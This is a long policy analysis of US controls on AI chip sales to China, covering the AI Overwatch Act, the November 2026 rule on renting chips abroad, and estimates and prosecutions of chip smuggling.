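Scholars at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also opposed the administration. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

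Some AI developers want tighter limits as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling these chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam points out that both sides have commercial interests, since chipmakers profit from Chinese customers while AI developers compete with them.

Too few chips had shipped by early 2026 for the sales record to settle the dispute. The case against sales is stronger in the short term, because an H200 adds to China's computing power as soon as it is switched on. The benefits of Chinese dependence on American chips would come later, and only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent.

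### What the AI Overwatch Act would do

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act eleven days after Trump's H200 announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft covered any processor at least as capable as the H20. The committee approved a revised version 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present. In April, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

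The Senate text sorts data-center chips into two groups. "Restricted" chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of 21 or more. BIS would have to refuse every license to sell them to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is well above the line. The H200 is below it on both measures, but only narrowly on density, which is roughly 19.4 (its TPP of 15,832 divided by a die area of about 814 square millimeters).

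BIS already presumes that it will refuse licenses for Blackwell chips, so the ban would change little at first. But the administration moved the H200 out of the presumption of denial with a rule that took effect on publication, and it could now do the same for Blackwell. Under the bill, a President who wanted to allow those sales would need Congress to act.

The ban also covers chips that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, if they reach the thresholds that BIS already uses to put chips on the control list. Nvidia could keep applying to sell the H200, but it couldn't design a successor for China with a TPP of, say, 15,000.

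The H200 is in the "covered" group of chips, which could still be sold. The H20 is also covered. It falls below all of the bill's performance thresholds, but its memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is nearly three times the separate limit of 1,400. BIS would have to send each proposed license to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in late summer. BIS would also have to name the buyer and the quantity, and certify that the sale wouldn't reduce supply for Americans or the US lead in total computing power.

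One certification requirement could block many sales by itself. BIS would have to state that the government has no information indicating that the buyer has supported, or will support, a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. BIS probably could not certify this for Tencent while the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company.

The bill would also cancel existing licenses for covered chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The Senate text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would prolong the freeze on its own licensing if it delayed.

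The versions differ in how long they protect the Blackwell ban and in what Congress can do about other sales. The House committee's text set the ban at two years or more, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). By December, the ban in the defense bill was 18 months, according to McGuire's reading in Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

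| Version | Blackwell-class sales to China | Congress's role in other sales |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, January 2026 | banned for at least two years | 30 days' notice, with a joint resolution to block a sale |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | banned, with thresholds fixed until 24 months after the strategy | 30 days' notice, with no special procedure to block a sale |
| Defense bill, December 2026 | banned for 18 months | power over advanced chip exports |

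If the defense bill became law around the end of 2026, an 18-month ban would last until about the middle of 2028. Trump would then have roughly half a year left in office during which he could allow Blackwell sales.

### How much power a notice gives Congress

The House committee took its procedure from the Arms Export Control Act, under which Congress has reviewed major weapons sales since the 1970s. A joint resolution blocking a sale needs a majority in both chambers and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Khawam writes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, and none has ultimately blocked a sale. Leaving the procedure out of the Senate bill therefore weakened Congress less than it might seem.

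Congress has most of its influence over arms sales before the official notice. The State Department informally tells the committees about a proposed sale, typically 20 to 40 days before that notice, and generally doesn't proceed while a committee leader has a "hold" on the sale. That custom took decades to develop. The Commerce Department has no equivalent for chips, and the Senate bill wouldn't create one. At first, the bill would mostly give Congress information and the chance to make a controversial sale politically difficult.

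Opponents of the bill have also argued that it intrudes on the President's power over foreign affairs. Khawam finds this unconvincing, with good reason, since the President's power over chip exports comes from Congress. Congress has taken back some of that power before, in the defense act for fiscal 1999, which moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's because of concern about technology reaching China.

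### The chipmakers' campaign

In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. Negotiators dropped it from that year's defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

Huang also publicly opposed the AI Overwatch Act. Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. Shortly before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticisms within two days, and two of the posts contained the same typo. The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm, but it did not identify who had paid for the campaign. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection.

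Lobbying continued after the bill entered the defense package. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies were urging the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Senate Democrats pressing him over his dealings with Xi. They had reason to worry, because the administration had already changed chip policy during trade talks.

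### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Supporters chose the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress passes a version of it every year and presidents rarely want to veto it. In July 2026, Banks secured a place for the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate's version (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The Senate's version also includes the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Within days, Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

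Senate Democrats then blocked their chamber's version of the bill over the war in Iran, and on July 22 the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Those votes are weak evidence of how much support chip controls have, because most House Democrats voted no over the war, and the Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act almost unanimously.

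In November Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after news of his affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. US prosecutors are also examining whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) reported that Huang returned to his post 11 days after he resigned. He told senators that he had never given the former executive sensitive or confidential information.

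House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, its senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang pursue profits at the expense of national security, as she put it. The administration stood by him. Huang testified that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered Nvidia's board access to officials who could reassure it about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

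The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) credits the criticism of Huang with pushing lawmakers to back the three chip bills. The timing supports part of that account. Scott gave the approval that allowed the bills into the final defense package shortly before the public hearing, so the hearing can't explain his decision, though the scandal of the previous month might. The bills also had broad support long before November. The GAIN AI Act had passed the Senate and was still dropped in the final negotiations. The scandal was probably the main reason these bills were not dropped too, because it made it politically damaging for anyone to be seen doing Nvidia a favor.

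House Republicans released the final text, which included all three measures, on December 8. According to McGuire, negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, and the package would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. As of December 9, the House had not voted but could do so that week.

Trump's signature was not certain either. In July he had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to sign the defense bill anyway, because Trump wanted more military spending and money for the war. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. He expected a deal in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia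 and Congress gained more control over the chips.

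## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could lawfully rent them in another country. For example, the owner of a data center in Malaysia would buy the chips, and engineers in Shanghai would run their programs on them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this practice in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

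### Why renting was lawful

In January 2009, thirteen years before it put AI chips on the control list, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated hosted software in much the same way. Letting foreigners use a program on an American server was not an export, as long as they couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

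The data center's supplier therefore needed a license only if shipping the chips to that buyer in that country required one, and the Chinese customer needed none. The owner of the chips could not be Chinese, because the license requirement for China already applied to Chinese companies abroad.

Renting chips is nearly as good as owning them for training a model. The customer rents the chips for a few weeks or months, downloads the finished weights and can then run the model on its own hardware in China. The main drawback is that the operator can close the account, or a government can change the rules, before training finishes.

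The amount of computing Chinese companies rented this way is hard to establish. BIS gave no figure when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, but that total includes projects for American companies, such as a $15 billion Google project.

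*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in the United States. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would pay for 300,000 chips, about a third of the nearly 900,000 that Khawam estimated China could buy directly under the January 2026 cap on H200 sales. The 300,000 figure is an upper limit on what Megaspeed could have rented to Chinese customers, since it may have had other customers and US officials suspect that some of its chips went to China itself.

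### What now needs a license

BIS (2026) said the rule would bring the treatment of remote access closer to existing controls on physical shipments. The rule still controls the chips and does not restrict renting itself. As Morrison Foerster explains, a company needs a license to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing in total to or for certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5.

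The rule applies regardless of where the data center is, so it affects a French company renting chips in Marseille to Chinese customers as much as a Malaysian company doing so in Johor. It covers the computers in entry 4A090 and the chips in entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Nvidia's H20 falls just outside 3A090, so a data center could apparently rent any number of H20s to Chinese customers without this license.

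The rule also doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States, because the license applies to exports and transfers abroad, and those chips never leave the country. The defense bill's provision on remote access could cover these rentals if it becomes law.

The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company willfully avoids the facts. A chipmaker that sells to a distributor with hundreds of ordinary customers may have no such knowledge, but one that sells 5,000 chips to a new company whose only announced tenant is Chinese would struggle to claim ignorance.

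The EAR treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, which can require a license even if the item hasn't moved. Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 H200s for local banks, and a year later the banks leave and a Chinese developer takes over the contract. The operator now needs a license before it rents the developer more than the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale.

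The new control sets no minimum for US content when a person knows of the prohibited use. The EAR normally exempt many foreign-made products in which controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of the value. A supplier could otherwise have argued that a $10 million foreign-made system containing $2 million worth of controlled chips was outside US jurisdiction.

**Linked data centers.** BIS adds up the computing power of facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. An operator that rents Chinese customers 400 H200s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta is below the threshold at each site. Together the sites provide about 12.7 million TPP, which is above the threshold, so whether the operator needs a license depends on whether the two are networked in this way.

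**Existing services.** Data centers that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this unusual wording because, if the chips arrived lawfully years ago, there may be no new export or transfer to penalize. It can instead threaten to block the operator's next shipment, which matters a great deal to a business that has to keep buying newer chips.

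Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, also reports an exemption for the systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos a user sees. These recommendation systems need a lot of computing power.

### The threshold in chips

Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the number that a data center can rent to Chinese companies without the license.

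| Chip | TPP per chip | Largest number within the threshold | Eight-chip server that crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 95th |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 | 42nd |

Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. On the B200 figure, the fifth rack crosses the line.

The threshold is small next to the clusters that train leading models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. An H800 has the same TPP as an H200, so the cluster had about 32.4 million TPP. The threshold is 37 percent of that. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, also in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s, or about 259 million TPP. The threshold is less than 5 percent of that total. Developers have since built much larger clusters.

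A smaller cluster can do the same work if it runs for longer. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which its own cluster could complete in about 57 days. With 757 H200s, it would take about 153 days. A Chinese company that could wait five months could therefore still train a model like V3 on rented chips without anyone needing the new license. It could not train a much larger model this way. Training with 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS set for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, would take those 757 chips more than ten years, assuming they ran at 40 percent of their peak speed.

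The limit is looser for running models. On the rough figures used earlier for a model with 70 billion weights, 757 H200s could serve up to about 156,000 people at once. The real number would be lower, but it would be enough for a substantial business. This fits the aim that BIS gives in the rule, which is to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term BIS uses here for AI.)

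The threshold works less well if a customer can go to several operators. Four unconnected data centers could each rent 750 H200s to the same Chinese company and stay below the threshold. The company would have 3,000 chips for running models or many separate experiments. Training one large model across all four sites would be difficult, and connecting them closely enough to do it well might make them count as linked data centers.

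It is also unclear whose computing counts toward the total. Morrison Foerster describes computing provided to "companies", which suggests that BIS adds all Chinese customers together. Wiley describes computing provided to "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own allowance. If an ordinary cloud provider rents 80 H200s to each of ten Chinese start-ups, the total is above the threshold under the first reading, but each start-up is far below it under the second. The first reading fits the rule's purpose better, because under the second a company could stay below the threshold by dividing a contract among several subsidiaries.

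### Licenses for five more countries

The second main part of the rule now requires a BIS license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries, whatever the customer's nationality. According to Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, meaning that chips sent there may end up elsewhere.

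The requirement has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold, so it applies even to a Malaysian university or a Brazilian bank that wants a single server with eight H200s. It doesn't apply to users with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. That exclusion doesn't cover the separate control on renting. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a country license, but its supplier still needs a license if the supplier knows the company will rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

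The table applies both parts to some invented data centers. None has a Chinese owner.

| Owner and location | Customers | License because of the country? | License because of the customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian, in Malaysia | Malaysian, 1,000 H200s | yes | no |
| Malaysian, in Malaysia | Chinese, 1,000 H200s | yes | yes |
| American, in Malaysia | Malaysian, 1,000 H200s | no, but monthly reports | no |
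| American, in Malaysia | Chinese, 1,000 H200s | no, but monthly reports | yes |
| French, in France | Chinese, 500 H200s | no | no |
| French, in France | Chinese, 1,000 H200s | no | yes |

This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. If a Malaysian customer needs computing next month, an American provider can install more chips while its local competitor waits for BIS. The security argument for treating them differently is that the US government can more easily investigate and punish a company based in the United States. But the exclusion depends on who owns the data center, and a customer can conceal its Chinese parent from an American owner as easily as from a Malaysian one.

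### Singapore and Malaysia respond

Singapore first defended its reputation. On November 16, the government said that the country does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). The next day, two ministries said they were talking to affected companies and to US officials about the scope of the controls (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026).

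In return, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

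Malaysia had more money at stake, and its lenders reacted before BIS published the rule. On November 13, with new controls expected and the Megaspeed case in the news, banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Their estimate is the clearest early sign of an economic cost, but it doesn't separate the effect of the expected rule from that of the investigation. A day earlier, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had said that Malaysia was considering a law to let it monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*).

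After the rule came out, Johari told operators to comply and said it would give investors "clear direction", though his other comments suggest it hadn't yet done so. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he was asking Washington about licensing and about data centers that serve third parties, both central to the rule. He planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects once he had official details. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a similar call for guidance on behalf of companies.

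Johari also said that the government had received no evidence of data center tenants illegally re-exporting chips, and added, "We cannot simply accuse" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Malaysia was nevertheless investigating Megaspeed's local unit.

On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But it would not accept a condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. He said he had told President Trump this at the ASEAN summit in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

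Anwar's description doesn't match the November rule, which restricts chips entering Malaysian data centers and the computing those data centers sell to Chinese customers. Neither Morrison Foerster nor Wiley mentions a requirement to send Malaysian-made chips to the United States. He may have been describing a separate trade negotiation, or combining it with the rule. He left open whether Malaysia would help stop a local data center from serving a Chinese developer.

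The US government has given Singapore and Malaysia a reason to cooperate. Stan reports that the US will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or Entity List designations. Both economies depend heavily on trade, so import restrictions could cost them more than losing some data centers. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that the rule could "snuff out" the region's data center boom. That seems too strong while American-owned projects remain exempt from the country license, but local owners have more reason to worry.

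### Can an operator know who its customer is?

Both the renting control and the exclusion for American users depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them.

An operator might sign a contract with a Singapore company that belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company, which belongs to a company in Shanghai. The operator can find the Singapore company in that country's business register. The Cayman Islands don't publish a full register of shareholders, so the operator has to ask the customer, pay a specialist to investigate, or look for other signs, such as engineers who log in mostly from China.

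BIS faced the same problem in 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2025) warned that complying could take more time and resources than checking names against a list, especially where ownership is opaque. BIS acknowledged "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data", in a passage quoted by Kharon, a company that sells such data.

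A Chinese company also has an incentive to reorganize, much as Huawei did when it sold Honor. It could move its headquarters to Singapore by putting a new company there at the top of the group. Its founders, engineers and main customers might all stay in China. The due diligence requirement mentions control as well as ownership, so BIS could argue that the real headquarters had not moved. But an operator would struggle to judge that from outside.

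An operator may rent its chips to a reseller, such as a Singapore cloud company, that rents them to someone else. The words "to or for" in the control appear to cover this arrangement, so the operator has to ask about its customer's customers.

The knowledge test gives an honest operator some protection if it is deceived, but the country license gives its supplier less. Thompson Coburn notes that unauthorized exports can be "strict liability" violations, meaning a company can be responsible without knowing it broke the law. If an exporter sends chips to a Malaysian data center because it wrongly believes the center's ultimate parent is American, its good faith may not be a complete defense.

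To apply the recommendation-system exemption, operators need to know even more about their customers' business. A social media company could train a video recommender and a language model on the same chips in the same day. Cloud operators usually don't inspect the jobs their customers run, and customers with valuable models have good reasons not to let them. Contracts and electricity use can suggest what a program was for, but can't prove it.

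### Does BIS have the people to enforce it?

BIS has to administer the rule, but its announcement says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's article, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule is just as binding, but officials who didn't draft it may find it harder to answer the detailed questions that companies and governments are already asking.

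The rule could add considerably to BIS's work. If half of Malaysia's 117 approved projects each applied for one license during the 90 days, BIS would have to decide roughly one application every working day for that country alone. The number could be lower, because many of those projects may have American parents and need no country license, or higher, because operators buy chips in batches and a single project could need several licenses. BIS must also handle applications from the other four countries, read the monthly reports and review H200 sales to China.

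Enforcement is harder than licensing. An inspector at a data center can count the chips and check their serial numbers, but can't tell from that who is using them. BIS would need customer contracts, payment records and access logs, mostly from companies outside the United States. This makes Wong's offer more valuable than a general promise of cooperation, since Singapore's government can compel a Singapore company to hand over its records more easily than American officials can. Malaysia's proposed monitoring law could help in the same way.

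### The dispute over earlier deployments

BIS also used the rule to make claims about whether earlier data center deals with Chinese customers were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable".

The 2009 and 2014 positions give operators a good first argument. If providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, an operator that obtained its chips legally broke no rule by renting them to a Chinese company. The operator could also fairly ask why BIS needed a new control in 2026 if the old ones already covered the practice.

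BIS's best reply is that some earlier deals may have violated license requirements for supplying the chips to the data center. A supplier always needed a license if the real buyer was a Chinese company behind a local front. BIS also warned in May 2025 that supplying a cloud provider could require a license if the supplier knew that the provider would train models for Chinese military-intelligence or weapons purposes. But such violations wouldn't show that renting to commercial Chinese customers was generally illegal, and it would be odd for BIS to give existing services 90 days if it had always prohibited them.

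The answer matters most to companies that stopped offering the service before November. They have no current service to license, but they could still be investigated for past shipments. Banks might also hesitate to finance new projects until the question is settled.

### What comments could change

The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. Cloud companies would benefit from a higher threshold. Supporters of tighter controls could cite the DeepSeek comparison and ask for a lower one, or for a limit on how long a customer may rent, since TPP measures a cluster's speed but not how long it is used.

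Other points need clearer wording more than a different policy. BIS could state whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. It could also list which checks are enough to identify a customer's ultimate parent, which would help small operators that can't afford investigators. Teo's "trusted access" would be a larger change. It might let vetted companies in Singapore buy chips without a separate license for each purchase, but BIS would need to trust the vetting.

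Operators with existing Chinese customers can't wait for BIS to respond to comments before they act. Their 90 days end four weeks after the comment period closes, and BIS doesn't have to revise the rule by then. They have to apply for a license, reduce what they rent to Chinese companies to below the threshold, or risk losing access to new chips.

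## Smuggling, investigations and chip tracking

Some Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad, and others bought chips that smugglers had brought into China without a license. Selling these chips is legal in China, and reporters have found dozens of dealers offering them. The total number smuggled is harder to establish, because the evidence comes mainly from those dealers and from schemes that investigators or journalists uncovered.

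### How many chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. In its median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 6 percent of the computing capacity China acquired that year for running models and 10 percent of the capacity it acquired for training them.

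The range is wide because the think tank multiplied a guess at the number of dealers in China by a guess at how many chips each one sells. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which borrowed the method, the plausible inputs are 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The resulting total is anywhere from about 7,800 to 1.8 million chips a year. Most of the uncertainty is about how many chips a typical dealer sells, which reporters can seldom check.

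Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, also added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, and got nearly 300,000 "H100 equivalents". (One equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, which has the same TPP as an H200, so a B200 counts as about 2.3.) To estimate total smuggling, it reduced this figure for allegations that may be false or overstated and raised it for smuggling that nobody noticed. Its median guess is that outsiders detect a quarter of the trade, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

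The count of diverted chips gave a median of 530,000 equivalents, and the dealer method gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025. That is about three-quarters of what Khawam calculated China could buy legally under the January 2026 cap on H200 sales.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, reached a lower figure by extending the think tank's 2024 estimate into 2025.

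| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| Zakaria | through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges of the three estimates overlap, but the overlap is weaker support than it seems because the two later estimates build on the first. Much of the gap between those two comes from different assumptions about the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, while Zakaria assumed more H100s.

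Epoch AI says its median estimate of smuggled computing power is roughly a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that total at about 2.8 million equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The smuggled share would then be closer to a quarter.

*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, *Financial Times*, 2025) concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, after the US government restricted the H20. The most sought-after model was the B200, which Nvidia could never legally sell there.

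None of these estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI thought that looser rules and the breakup of several large operations might reduce smuggling, but it made no forecast.

### The Super Micro case

Two entries make up about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. The larger is a criminal case in New York against people connected to the American server maker Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose ties to Nvidia's chief executive led to the congressional inquiry.

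In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and senior executive of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, and that many of the servers then went to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025.

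That period falls within the three months the *Financial Times* studied. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so those servers could have fetched between $765 million and about $1 billion. The newspaper's estimate of "at least" $1 billion therefore either includes some of those servers or is quite low.

In December prosecutors added a second fugitive to the case, as Chang had already avoided arrest. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Sam Shao, a Chinese citizen, of using his companies as a front to order servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. The US attorney said some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Liaw is awaiting trial. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*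 (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that the charges do not allege direct involvement by Nvidia or Jensen Huang.

Reporters found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treated the 50,000 missing chips as a separate case with different suppliers, and allowed for the possibility that none had gone to China. The new indictment makes that possibility less likely, but it also ties Megaspeed to the Super Micro defendants, so Epoch AI's list may include some chips twice.

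### Operation Gatekeeper and smaller cases

In October 2025, prosecutors in Texas won guilty pleas in a smaller smuggling case from Alan Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and his sentencing was set for February 18, 2026.

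The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against two other businessmen, Tom Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers put a fake brand name on Nvidia chips in American warehouses. CyberScoop reported that an undercover agent watched them relabel chips in New Jersey, and that BIS had seized a mislabeled shipment in Atlanta months earlier. The chips left directly from the United States, where American investigators have the most power. The AI policy analyst Lennart Heim asked in The Wire China how many other such schemes there were.

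In Los Angeles, prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025 with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips, an offense that carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to the Justice Department. Ten months later, a defendant prosecuted by the same office received a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). That is far below the maximum, though one sentence is little guide to what the Super Micro defendants would face if convicted. At Epoch AI's resale prices, smuggling $100 million worth of chips could yield a profit of $50 million to $100 million before expenses.

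### Inspections, sellers and penalties

BIS officers can visit a buyer before the bureau approves a license, or after delivery to check whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. BIS can make these visits, called end-use checks, in China only with the cooperation of China's Commerce Ministry, so it has to catch most smuggled chips before they reach the country.

An inspection is useful only if the inspector can recognize the product. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouses, first for the manufacturer's auditors and then for a Commerce Department inspection, after the real servers had already gone to China. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared before the inspectors came, which suggests that short notice matters as much as the number of visits.

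BIS also relies on sellers to know their customers, and in May 2025 it listed warning signs for buyers of AI chips. They include a customer that bought no advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, and a data center that can't show it has enough power and cooling to run what it ordered. Several accused buyers would have shown such signs. Geng and Yang's company, ALX Solutions, opened shortly after the 2022 controls, according to Freifeld. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company had no capacity to store or use the servers it was buying.

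These checks can work. After prosecutors brought a second case involving Super Micro servers in March 2026, Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the would-be smugglers had failed its review and received no chips from it. The checks work less well further down the supply chain. Huang testified in December that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened with its "customer's customer's customer". The checks may not work at all if the seller's own executives are part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege of Liaw and Chang.

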